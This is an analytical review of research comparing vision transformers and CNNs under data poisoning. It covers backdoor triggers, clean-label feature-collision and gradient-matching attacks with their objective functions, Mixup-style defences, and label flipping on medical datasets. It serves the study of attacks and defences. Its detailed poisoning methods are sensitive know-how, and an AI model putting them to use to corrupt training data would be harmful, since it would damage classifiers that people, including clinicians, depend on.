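The 30-by-30 square touches four tokens when it sits in a corner. Elsewhere it can span two or three tokens along each axis, so it touches four, six or nine. The square has 195 possible starting positions along each axis and spans only two tokens at 39 of them. If every position is equally likely, it touches four tokens 4% of the time, six tokens 32% of the time and nine tokens 64% of the time.

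Alignment should matter less for this larger square. At 87% of its positions, it completely covers one token and parts of others. That token always has the same content if the square is plain white, but with a patterned trigger, its content depends on which part of the pattern falls there.

### Aligned, misaligned and blended triggers

*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested alignment directly. Two ResNets and two DeiTs, all pretrained on ImageNet, were fine-tuned for one epoch at a 10% poisoning rate. The DeiTs use 16-by-16-pixel tokens. The patch triggers were white squares, and the blended trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

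| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 × 16, aligned with one token | 91.53 | 94.08 | 96.29 | 96.30 |
| 16 × 16, shifted by 8 pixels each way | 92.43 | 94.58 | 91.07 | 94.04 |
| 24 × 24, in the corner | 92.74 | 95.53 | 97.10 | 96.64 |
| 32 × 32, covering four whole tokens | 93.53 | 95.70 | 97.52 | 98.75 |
| Blended, 2% strength in training | 94.83 | 94.73 | 21.21 | 21.64 |
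| Blended, 4% strength in training | 99.22 | 99.89 | 91.48 | 94.81 |

Shifting the small square eight pixels off the grid lowered the ASR by 5.22 points on DeiT-T and 2.26 points on DeiT-S, but raised it slightly on both ResNets. Both DeiTs had a higher ASR than either ResNet when the square was aligned, but after the shift DeiT-T had the lowest ASR of the four models and DeiT-S fell below ResNet-50.

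Yuan and colleagues intervened by moving the trigger without changing its size or colour. The shift changed both its position and its alignment, but the ResNets' results suggest that position alone did not make the trigger harder to learn. The effects are small, and the comparison gives only one figure per model and setting, so the size of the alignment effect is uncertain.

The two architectures differ far more on blended triggers. When the trigger image was blended in at 2% strength during training, the ASR was about 73 percentage points lower on the DeiTs than on the ResNets. Doubling the strength to 4% reduced the gap to between 5 and 8 points. The gap probably arises because a blended trigger changes every token slightly, so no single token stands out, but Yuan and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

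The 2% result also depends on an unusual test, in which Yuan and colleagues raised the picture's strength to 20% when they attacked the trained models. The picture could change a pixel by at most about 5 of 255 brightness levels in training, but by up to 51 in testing. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can learn a very faint pattern and then respond to a version ten times as strong.

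The ResNets' high ASR at 2% also came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 69.10% to 58.68% on ResNet-18 and from 76.13% to 69.16% on ResNet-50. Both DeiTs lost less than one point. The ResNets may have learned an imprecise rule that also affected ordinary images, which would make their backdoors easier to notice.

### Does attention capture cause the backdoor?

Yuan and colleagues averaged DeiT-T's attention maps over all layers. The aligned square greatly increased the attention on its own token, but the misaligned square and the blended picture had little effect. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* reports that heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a prediction highlight the trigger in ViTs but not in CNNs.

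However, the misaligned square still had an ASR of 91.07% on DeiT-T, and the blended picture reached 91.48% at the higher training strength. A backdoor can therefore work in a ViT without an obvious change in the average attention map. The maps are evidence that capturing attention is one way a backdoor can work, but not that every ViT backdoor depends on it.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yuan and colleagues compared a plain white square with a pattern they had optimised to attract attention in DeiT-T, placing both triggers in the same token and using the same training settings.

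| Poison rate | ASR, white square | ASR, attention-optimised pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 96.29% | 100.00% |
| 4% | 95.64% | 100.00% |
| 3% | 95.34% | 100.00% |
| 2% | 94.19% | 100.00% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 100.00% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 95.25% |

The white square stopped working when the poisoning rate fell from 2% to 1%, much as BadNets failed at 1% on the smaller ViTs that Zhu and colleagues tested. The optimised pattern still worked with a fifth of that amount. The same pattern had an ASR of only 0.02% on a clean DeiT-T, so the model had to learn from poisoned data to associate the pattern with the attacker's class, and attracting attention was not enough.

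The optimised pattern may also have been easier to learn for other reasons, such as its contrast or texture. A more direct test would limit other tokens' attention to the trigger in a poisoned ViT, without changing the image, and measure how far the ASR falls. Yuan and colleagues' result also cannot establish that ViTs need less poison than CNNs, because they did not build an equivalent optimised trigger for their ResNets.

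The trigger didn't have to fill the token either. An optimised 4 by 4 pixel pattern, centred in one token, covered only 16 of the token's 256 pixels but had an ASR of 99.87% at a 10% poisoning rate. Filling the token may help a plain square, but a sufficiently distinctive pattern can work without it.

### Moving the trigger after training

If other tokens can attend to a trigger wherever it appears, a ViT might recognise it at positions not used in training. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting each backdoor with the trigger at one position, then moving the trigger at test time and averaging the ASR over all positions.

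In the CNN, the average attack success rate (ASR) was around 10% in all four settings. The trigger worked at its original position, but shifting it by a few pixels made the ASR drop sharply. In the ViT, a trigger planted at the centre had an average ASR of 99.30% if it replaced the original pixels and 79.76% if it added a weaker pattern to them. As Liu and colleagues increased the strength of the added pattern eightfold, the average rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

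Even in the ViT, the effect depended on where the trigger appeared. Added patterns planted at the centre worked poorly in the four corner tokens, and one planted in the top-left token worked well only along its own row and column. Position embeddings might explain this, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that tokens in the same row or column of a trained ViT tend to have similar position embeddings. However, the experiment did not vary the embeddings.

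Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to self-attention, but their main comparison changes too many things at once to establish this. The CNN had only three convolutional layers and two dense layers, and used 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 images with 3×3-pixel triggers. The ViT was pretrained and used 224×224-pixel ImageNet images with 16×16-pixel triggers. Dense layers also give each position its own weights, so they, rather than convolution, could make the small CNN sensitive to position.

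Liu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which is a more realistic CNN and removes the difference in dataset. They planted triggers of 3 by 3 and 9 by 9 pixels in the top-left corner, and the average ASRs were 5.04% and 7.52%. The triggers worked only close to their original position. This makes the finding for CNNs more credible, but both triggers were still smaller than the ViT's, and neither started at the centre.

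The size of each shift matters too. Liu and colleagues moved the trigger by one pixel at a time in the CNNs and by 16 pixels in the ViT. A 16-pixel shift always places the whole trigger inside another token, so $E(m \circ t)$ stays the same and only the position embedding changes. A 16-by-16 trigger can occupy 209 × 209 = 43,681 positions in the image, and the ViT test covered the 196 that align with the token grid. It left out the shifts of 1 to 15 pixels that would split the trigger between tokens.

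CNNs also have a grid: ResNet-18 reduces a 224-by-224 image to 7 by 7 cells. Away from the image's edges, its convolutional features move by exactly one cell when a pattern moves by 32 pixels. A smaller shift can change which pixels the layers sample. The published ResNet-18 maps cover only shifts of up to 10 or 30 pixels, so they don't include the 32-pixel shift that would be most comparable to moving a trigger by one token.

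Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that the effect is less general, even among ViTs. They enlarged a plain BadNets trigger to fill one token in ViT-Base. On ImageNet, it had an ASR of 99.93% at its original position but averaged 1.17% over all positions. On three other datasets, the average was between 11.24% and 14.54%. Self-attention can let a trigger work at new positions, depending on the trigger and how the model learned it.

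Where the attacker places the trigger during training can matter too. Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022), in *TrojViT*, report ASRs of 89.6% and 94.7% for two trigger positions in a ViT. They expect a CNN to be insensitive to such a change because convolution is local, but give no CNN result. They compared backdoors made with different trigger positions, whereas Liu and colleagues moved the trigger after planting the backdoor, so the results don't directly conflict.

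### Token size

Smaller tokens split a trigger of fixed size into more pieces. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found that ViT-L/14, with 14-pixel tokens, was more robust than ViT-B/32, with 32-pixel tokens. They suspect this is because their 22-by-22-pixel trigger crossed several of the smaller tokens.

The patch geometry is consistent with this explanation. In the bottom-right corner of a 224-by-224 image, the trigger lies entirely within one of ViT-B/32's 49 tokens and covers 47% of it. In ViT-L/14, it touches four of 256 tokens, covering one completely and the other three partly. But this is also a problem for the explanation, because only ViT-L/14, the supposedly more robust model, has a token made up entirely of trigger pixels.

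Pawlak and colleagues did not isolate token size, because ViT-L/14 also has twice as many layers as ViT-B/32 (24 versus 12) and more than three times as many parameters. Zhu and colleagues' three ViTs behaved very differently at 1% poison even though their tokens were the same size. Comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 after the same pretraining would be a cleaner test of token size.

Pawlak and colleagues studied model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, rather than how easily training plants a backdoor. In their main test on ViT-B/32, they merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones. The ASR for plain BadNets fell to 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A trigger optimised against the pretrained model had higher ASRs of 27.29% and 84.01%, respectively.

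Pawlak and colleagues found that optimised triggers of this kind could work even when every merged model was clean. These triggers exploit weaknesses already present in the pretrained model, much as adversarial examples do. A difference in robustness after merging could therefore reflect those weaknesses, or how well a backdoor survives merging, rather than how readily a ViT with smaller tokens learns from poisoned images. Any effect of token size on data poisoning is still an inference.

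### Image frequencies

Another proposed difference is in how the two architectures handle image frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes across an image. A smooth shadow consists mostly of low frequencies, fine texture and pixel noise contain more high frequencies, and a square with sharp edges contains both.

Most of the evidence for a difference between the architectures comes from studies of adversarial examples. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered attacks by frequency and found that ViTs resisted high-frequency changes better than CNNs did, and that adding convolutional modules to ViTs could weaken this resistance. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that adversarial changes computed for ViTs had more energy in low frequencies than those computed for a ResNet-18, and suggested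 that the absence of convolution explains the ViTs' robustness. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on ViTs worked mainly through low and middle frequencies.

These experiments altered the frequencies of attacks on already trained models. They give some reason to expect that a CNN would learn a faint high-frequency trigger more readily than a ViT, but they did not test this. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) shows that CNNs can learn a nearly invisible high-frequency trigger spread over the whole image, but not that ViTs learn it less readily.

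*FreqDoor* (2026) varied a trigger's frequencies directly, but in vision-language models, which process images together with text. The researchers kept a backdoored model fixed and restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time. In one model, InstructBLIP, the ASR was 50.4% with low frequencies, 4.0% with middle and 3.2% with high.

*FreqDoor* also reports a signal-to-noise measure of 29.23 decibels for the low-frequency images and 47.68 for the high-frequency ones, which means the typical pixel change was about eight times as large in the low-frequency images. Their higher ASR could therefore come from the trigger's strength rather than its frequency. The test also examined which parts of an already learned trigger activated the backdoor, rather than which frequencies were easiest to learn, and had no CNN for comparison.

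In Yuan and colleagues' blended results, the DeiTs learned a cartoon trigger far less well than the ResNets at 2% training strength. This doesn't fit a simple frequency explanation, because a cartoon with large flat areas has much of its energy in low frequencies, and a ViT that favours them should learn it easily. A proper test would plant low- and high-frequency triggers of equal strength in the training data of both architectures and compare how much poison each needs.

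## Poisoned images that keep their correct labels

The backdoors described so far relied on wrong labels, which a careful person can find and correct. Clean-label attacks avoid this weakness by keeping the correct labels. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), they interfere with how the network represents an image internally, rather than tying a visible trigger to a false label.

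Architecture can affect vulnerability to clean-label attacks in a second way, because the attacker usually calculates the pixel changes from a particular network's features or gradients, which differ between a CNN and a ViT.

### Feature collision

The last layer of a classifier takes features as input. These are numbers that the earlier layers (the encoder) compute from the image. Two images that look quite different can have nearly the same features, and in a feature collision attack, the attacker creates such a pair on purpose.

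*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) used this idea to make a network misclassify one chosen test image. The hidden-trigger attack, published in 2020, uses it to plant a backdoor. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $g$ a genuine image of the attacker's class, and $s^{+}$ an image of the class to be misread, called the source class, with the trigger added. The attacker looks for an image $z$ that solves

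$$\min_{z}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi(s^{+})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-g\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps every pixel of $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of $g$, so $z$ looks like $g$ and its label is correct. The objective brings the features of $z$ close to those of the triggered image. The trigger never appears in the training set.

Suppose an encoder has only three features, which respond to dogs, to fish and to the trigger. An ordinary dog has features (5, 0, 0), a fish (0, 5, 0) and a dog with the trigger (5, 0, 3). The poison looks like a fish and carries the label "fish", but its features are (4.9, 0.1, 2.9). To fit that label without misclassifying ordinary dogs, the last layer has to give the third feature a positive weight. For example, it could subtract the first feature, add the second and add twice the third, then answer "fish" if the total is positive. The ordinary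 dog scores −5 and the fish 5, so both are classified correctly. The poison and the dog with the trigger both score 1, so the model classifies both as fish.

This attack works only if the victim's encoder gives the poison roughly the features the attacker planned. In the *Poison Frogs!* experiments, the attacker knew the model and its parameters. The attack succeeded every time on a dog-versus-fish task when the victim retrained only the last layer. When the victim retrained all the layers, the features could change during training, and an attack with 50 poisons succeeded up to 60% of the time.

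Chen Zhu and colleagues, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), tried to poison models whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. Their attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. As *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) explains, a linear classifier that gives all the surrounding points one label must give the same label to every point between them. This holds for any linear last layer, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to a different encoder, where the same poisons may no longer surround the target. A CNN and a ViT could well arrange the same images differently, so poisons built on one may fail on the other.

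### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) describes feature collision as a way to avoid solving the nested optimisation problem that defines poisoning, in which the attacker must predict the result of the victim's whole training run. It also reports the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch, which have no pretrained features to collide with.

Witches' Brew, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2021, uses another shortcut, gradient matching, to make a model classify one particular test image $x_a$ as the attacker's class $t$. If the attacker could add $x_a$ to the training set with the label $t$, the model would memorise it. Instead, the attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the parameters in nearly the same way.

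Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on $x_a$ with label $t$, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels:

$$g_a = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_a),\,t\big), \qquad g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

One training step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_p$. To a first approximation, this changes the attacker's loss by

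$$\ell\big(f_{\theta-\eta g_p}(x_a),\,t\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x_a),\,t\big) \approx -\eta\; g_a \cdot g_p$$

The attacker's loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions and stays about the same if they are at right angles. The attacker therefore chooses small pixel changes $\delta_i$ that minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_a \cdot g_p}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

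The attacker has to calculate the gradients on a stand-in model, because the victim's model hasn't been trained yet. The gradients have one entry per parameter, and a CNN and a ViT have different parameters, so aligning the gradients for a ResNet's filters doesn't guarantee that they will align for a ViT's attention matrices.

Some of the effect does transfer between architectures. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) used gradient matching for a harmless purpose, to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone has trained a model on it. They slightly altered 0.1% of the images in ImageNet-1K, about 1,280, without changing the labels, aiming to make any model trained on the data link certain random-noise images, known only to the owner, with randomly chosen classes. They tested DeiTs and ResNets of several sizes and could still detect that the data had been used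 when the owner's model and the other party's had different architectures, though with less confidence.

This is evidence that both families respond to gradient matching, but the test is less demanding than an attack. It checks only whether the secret class is among the model's ten most likely answers more often than chance. A noise image also has no true class, so the poison doesn't have to outweigh evidence for the correct answer, as it would with a real photograph.

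### Six models and one hidden trigger

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* makes the most direct clean-label comparison of the two families. For each of ten pairs of a source class and an attacker's class, such as "mountain bike" and "iPod", the researchers made 600 poisoned images with the hidden-trigger method, using a 30-by-30-pixel trigger. They added these images to ImageNet and retrained only the last layer for ten epochs, then averaged the attack success rates across the ten pairs.

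The 600 poisons are about 0.05% of ImageNet, but they all carry the label of a single class. That class has about 1,280 genuine images, so the poisons make up roughly a third of it once they are added.

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*. They revised the result for CaiT, a deeper ViT with separate attention layers for the class token, and added ResMLP, which splits images into tokens but has no attention. They also tested BadNets and WaNet, two attacks that relabel the poisoned images, again with frozen encoders. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

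| Model | Hidden trigger, 2022 | Hidden trigger, 2024 | BadNets, 2024 | WaNet, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 63.0 | 12.8 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 52.4 | 32.2 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 38.4 | 46.2 | 35.4 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 41.8 |
| CaiT | 83.9 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 29.3 |
| ResMLP | – | 23.2 | 27.0 | 27.8 |

With PatchConv counted as a transformer, as in the 2022 work, the three CNNs have a mean ASR of (55.0 + 41.8 + 34.8) / 3 = 43.9% and the three transformers (61.4 + 38.4 + 83.9) / 3 = 61.2%, a gap of 17.4 points. However, ASR differs by up to 20.2 points among the CNNs and up to 45.5 among the transformers, and PatchConv has a lower ASR than two of the three CNNs. There are 20 ways to label three of these six models "transformers", and 3 of them give the transformers a mean ASR at least 17.4 points higher than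 that of the CNNs. If the family made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would therefore occur 15% of the time.

That calculation depends on whether PatchConv counts as a CNN or a ViT. Subramanya and colleagues describe it as a convolutional network with its average pooling replaced by an attention block, which makes it mostly a CNN. Counting it as a CNN and using CaiT's revised figure gives means of 42.5% for the CNNs and 71.5% for the ViTs. The families no longer overlap, because the lower ViT, at 61.4%, is above the highest CNN, at 55.0%. This is better evidence for a family difference, but it rests on only two ViTs. Both would rank above all four CNNs by chance in 1 of 15 arrangements, or about 7% of the time.

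The order is the same under BadNets, with both ViTs above all four CNNs, but this is weaker evidence than a new experiment would provide because the encoders are the same. The pattern doesn't hold under WaNet, where CaiT ranks fourth of the seven, below ResNet50 and PatchConv, after ranking first under the hidden trigger. Subramanya and colleagues call the ViT the least robust architecture, but CaiT's average over their three attacks is higher than ViT-Base's, at 59.9% compared with 57.6%.

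The choice of classes also has a large effect. With ViT-Base, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for misclassifying can openers as cockatoos to 84% for misclassifying electric locomotives as tiger beetles. Across the ten class pairs, the standard deviation was between 11.5 and 22.8 percentage points for the four models with published breakdowns.

Comparing two models on the same pairs removes much of this variation. ViT-Base had a higher ASR than ResNet50 on nine of the ten pairs and tied on the other, with an average difference of 26.6 points, so these two encoders clearly differ in vulnerability. PatchConv had a higher ASR than ResNet50 on five pairs and a lower one on the other five. Testing more pairs would give a more precise estimate for each model, but finding out how typical the difference between ViT-Base and ResNet50 is would require testing more models from each family.

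### Replacing attention inside one model

In a more controlled experiment, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with the layers that ResMLP uses to mix information between tokens. These layers give each token position a learned weight that, unlike an attention weight, stays the same for every image after training. They trained both versions on clean ImageNet and attacked the last layer as before.

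| Attack | ASR with self-attention | ASR with fixed mixing weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% |
| BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| WaNet | 27.4% | 20.4% |

The attack success rate fell under all three attacks, including by 18.8 percentage points under the hidden-trigger attack. This is the best evidence in either study that attention itself makes a frozen encoder easier to backdoor, and it fits the idea that a trigger can capture attention.

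Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, so the modified model may react less to the trigger partly because it extracts less information from images in general. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern, since VGG16 has slightly lower clean accuracy than the modified model but a much higher ASR under the hidden trigger. The experiment compares attention with fixed mixing between tokens, not with convolution. The modified ViT-Small had a higher hidden-trigger ASR than ResNet50 but a lower one than ResNet18 and VGG16, so removing attention didn't make it safer than CNNs in general.

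### What a frozen encoder can show

With the encoder frozen, the class scores are $W\phi(x)+b$, and training can change only $W$ and $b$. Adding the trigger to an image changes the scores by exactly

$$W\big(\phi(x^{+})-\phi(x)\big)$$

Poisoned training can change $W$, but not the difference in brackets. In the earlier example, the trigger raised the third feature by 3, and a weight of 2 was enough to change the prediction from dog to fish. If the trigger had raised that feature by only 0.3, the last layer would have needed a weight above 16. If the trigger had not changed the encoder's output at all, no weight would have worked.

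The comparison therefore measures how strongly pretrained features react to a small square, and how closely the attacker could match those features with small pixel changes. This is useful to anyone who downloads an encoder and trains only a new last layer. It doesn't measure how readily convolution or self-attention layers learn a trigger, because those layers weren't trained on the poisoned images. The encoders also came from different pretraining recipes, which could have affected their reaction to a trigger.

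The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* tests more directly how models react to the trigger. The researchers added the trigger to half of the ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features to tell which half an image came from. The ViT's features gave the highest accuracy, in line with its high ASR, and ResMLP's gave lower accuracy. The result for VGG16 is unclear, because its accuracy is relatively high according to the text but the lowest of all according to the figure's caption. The researchers don't consider the test conclusive.

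They also trained two models from scratch on BadNets poison, so that every layer could learn from it. The ASR was 98.4% for ViT-Small and 89.2% for ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% with frozen encoders. The gap between the models shrank from 42 points to about 9, though part of it may be hidden because ViT-Small's ASR is close to the 100% maximum. The from-scratch figures also average five class pairs instead of ten. Even so, they show that ResMLP's architecture can learn the trigger, despite its low ASR with a frozen encoder.

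This run used relabelled poison and included no CNN. It is still unknown whether ViTs are also more vulnerable than CNNs to the hidden-trigger attack when all their layers train on the poison. *Poison Frogs!* gives some reason to expect the attack to succeed less often in both families, because the features the attacker matched would change during training.

### Gradient matching on a small ViT

In the undergraduate thesis *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peery (2023) fine-tuned all the layers of DeiT-Ti/16, a small DeiT that uses 16-by-16-pixel patches, starting from public pretrained weights. The fine-tuning data was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and Peery poisoned it with Witches' Brew or a variant of that attack.

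Peery first tested the ordinary attack with DeiT's recommended training for CIFAR-100, which makes heavy random changes to the training images. The attacker could alter 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The attack failed, although it had worked in an easier preliminary run where Peery calculated the poison halfway through training and then continued from exactly the same parameters. These results suggest that DeiT can learn from such poison, but that the poison loses its effect when the victim's training takes a different path.

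Peery then switched to CIFAR-10, with light changes to the training images (flips and crops). 1% of the images (500) were poisoned to make the model classify one particular dog as a frog. The unmodified attack now succeeded in all eight training runs. Clean accuracy stayed between 70.5% and 74.1%, compared with 73% for a model trained on clean data.

Peery concludes that DeiT is naturally more robust to gradient matching, but trained no CNN for comparison. The thesis takes its ResNet-18 figures from Geiping and colleagues, who reported success in 91% of their CIFAR-10 trials with 1% poison and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. Peery's closest test used the same poison rate but allowed changes of up to 32 levels, and the attack succeeded in all eight attempts. These conditions were easier for the attacker and there was only one target image, so the result doesn't show that DeiT is more vulnerable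 than ResNet-18, but it gives no sign that DeiT is more robust either.

The early failure has simpler possible explanations. Peery changed the dataset, image size, training recipe and number of poisons between the failed test and the successful one. In a later test on CIFAR-10 with light changes to the images, the unmodified attack failed again at 0.1% poison, so heavy image changes can't be the only reason. Fifty randomly chosen images may be too few for the attack to work.

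Peery's main contribution is a way to choose which images to alter instead of picking them at random. One method picks the images on which the attacker's objective can improve fastest, and another picks those whose training gradient is already closest to the attacker's direction. The next experiments used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, which gives 16 tokens, and poisoned only some of the tokens in each image. The table totals the results for four target images at 1% poison, again with light changes to the training images.

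| Tokens altered per image | Largest pixel change | Random images | Fastest improvement | Best-aligned gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 of 16 | 32 levels | 12 of 15 runs | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 12 of 16 | 16 levels | 6 of 12 runs | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 8 of 16 | 32 levels | 5 of 12 runs | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Under the two tighter limits, choosing the images deliberately rather than at random roughly doubled the number of successes. Each group of three or more runs used the same target and the same poison, so the twelve runs amount to four independent attacks at most. Results also varied widely by target. With random images, getting a frog classified as a dog always succeeded under all three limits, whereas getting a dog classified as a frog always failed under the two tighter ones.

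The experiments gave little support to Peery's expectation that cutting images into tokens would make attacks easier because attackers might need to alter only a few tokens. In one series on 32-by-32 images with four tokens, altering one token failed in all five runs and altering three succeeded in all five. In another, on the 64-by-64 images, altering 8 of 16 tokens failed in all three runs and altering 12 succeeded in all three. The share of the image that the attacker altered seemed to matter more than the number of tokens. Nothing in this result is specific to self-attention, so a CNN might respond the same way.

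*Megatron* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates above 90% for a clean-label attack designed for transformers, and argues that methods borrowed from CNNs work less well on ViTs. If this is right, a ViT's resistance to an older attack may be due more to the attack's design than to the ViT. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no newer clean-label comparison of CNNs and ViTs. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026) covers only poisoned images whose labels were changed.

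### Blending the training images

The recommended training for DeiT includes Mixup and CutMix, two ways of blending training images. Mixup takes two images with their labels and forms a weighted average of both:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, mixup blends images of a frog and a truck into one image in which both are faintly visible, and labels it "60% frog, 40% truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and divides the label similarly.

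Mixup and CutMix could plausibly weaken gradient matching. Mixup with $\lambda = 0.6$ shrinks a 32-level pixel change to about 19 levels, blends in an unrelated image, and changes the label. CutMix can cover part of the altered area. Training may then follow different gradients from the ones the attacker aligned.

Peery tested this on CIFAR-10 with the dog-to-frog target, 0.1% poison and no limit on the number of tokens. The attacker knew about the blending and used it in the stand-in model too. The table shows the attacker's average loss at the end of training, which is lower when the model gives "frog" a higher probability.

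| Choice of images | Loss without blending | Loss with blending |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 8.652 | 4.442 |
| Fastest improvement | 3.047 | 3.789 |
| Best-aligned gradient | 0.197 | 3.130 |

Only the attack in the bottom row succeeded. It worked in all three runs without blending but failed in both runs that Peery completed with blending. A loss of 0.197 corresponds to a probability of about 82% for "frog", and 3.130 to about 4%.

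Peery recommends Mixup and CutMix as an effective defence on this basis, but the evidence is thin. The defence stopped the attack on one target image, for which all three runs without the defence succeeded and both runs with it failed. If the defence had no effect, three successes in five runs would all fall in the undefended group one time in ten. Peery also added label smoothing, which moves some of each label's weight to the other classes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three techniques.

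In the top row, blending lowered the attacker's loss from 8.652 to 4.442, although the attack failed either way. Blended labels and label smoothing both train a model to make less confident predictions, which raises the probability it assigns to wrong classes and may explain the drop. The loss is therefore a poor measure of the defence when no attack succeeds, and the evidence for the defence is in the bottom row.

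If randomly changing the training images protects ViTs, it probably protects CNNs too. Peery cites Geiping and colleagues' finding that other random changes to the images cut the success of gradient matching on CNNs from 100% to 32.5%. A ViT trained with Mixup and CutMix may therefore look more resistant than a CNN trained without them because of that difference in training. An attacker can also prepare for such changes. Bouaziz and colleagues averaged their gradients over many randomly altered copies of each image, and could still detect their data in DeiTs and ResNets trained with strong random changes.

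## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

An attacker who only wants to lower a model's accuracy can corrupt either the labels or the images. Wrong labels train the network to give wrong answers. "Unlearnable" images keep their correct labels but contain faint added noise, which the network learns instead of the images' content.

### How a network learns from wrong labels

Networks tolerate a lot of random label flipping, at least early in training. Suppose a dataset has nine tissue types, and an attacker flips half of the labels in each class, spreading them evenly over the other eight classes. Half of the tumour images are still labelled "tumour", and 6.25% have each of the other labels. The network first learns the features that tumour images share. Its best prediction from those features is 50% for "tumour" and 6.25% for each other class, so its top answer is still correct.

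At that point, the correctly labelled tumour images push the "tumour" score up with a strength of 0.5, and an equal number of mislabelled ones push it down with the same strength, so the two effects cancel out. Further training can reduce the loss only by using details that distinguish one image from another to memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured both phases on PathMNIST, a colorectal cancer image dataset with nine classes and 89,996 training images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. Random flips are spread equally across the wrong classes, while plausible flips favour the classes to which a separately trained model assigns the highest probability for that image.

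| Labels flipped | Random: best epoch | Random: last epochs | Plausible: best epoch | Plausible: last epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 94.40 | 84.01 | 93.34 | 86.00 |
| 50% | 93.82 | 52.25 | 76.63 | 56.54 |
| 90% | 13.42 | 10.21 | 20.77 | 15.13 |

With half the labels flipped at random, the network reached 93.82% accuracy, then fell by more than 40 percentage points as training continued. With 90% flipped, each wrong label is slightly more common than the right one (11.25% against 10%), so there is no correct pattern left for the network to learn first.

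Plausible flips did more damage at 50%, where accuracy reached only 76.63% even at the best epoch. These flips concentrate errors in a few similar-looking classes instead of spreading them over eight. Ma and colleagues designed them to resemble human annotators' mistakes, but an attacker who knows which diseases look alike could try to produce the same effect.

Concentrating the flips also reduces the number an attacker needs. If a rare disease accounts for 500 of 10,000 training images, relabelling 300 of them as "normal" makes "normal" the most common label for that disease, at a poison rate of only 3%.

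### One CNN and two ViTs with flipped labels

Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*. They trained ResNet18, ViT-Small and ViT-Base from scratch on two medical datasets, randomly flipping 0% to 90% of the labels in 10-point steps. One dataset has 27,132 training X-rays in three classes (COVID, other infection and normal), and the other has 100,000 training images of nine tissue types. They repeated each run three times.

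Accuracy fell for all three models as the noise increased. Khanal and colleagues plot the accuracy at each level without printing the values, but they report significance tests on the best epoch:

| Dataset | ResNet18 against ViT-Small |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Similar accuracy, no significant difference |
| Tissue images | ResNet18 more accurate, significant at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% noise |

The ViTs were no more robust than the CNN on either dataset, and they were less accurate on one. The X-ray comparison has fewer useful noise levels because, with three classes, the correct label is no longer the most common once more than two thirds of the labels are wrong. At 70% noise and above, any model that learns the most common label for each type of image will fail.

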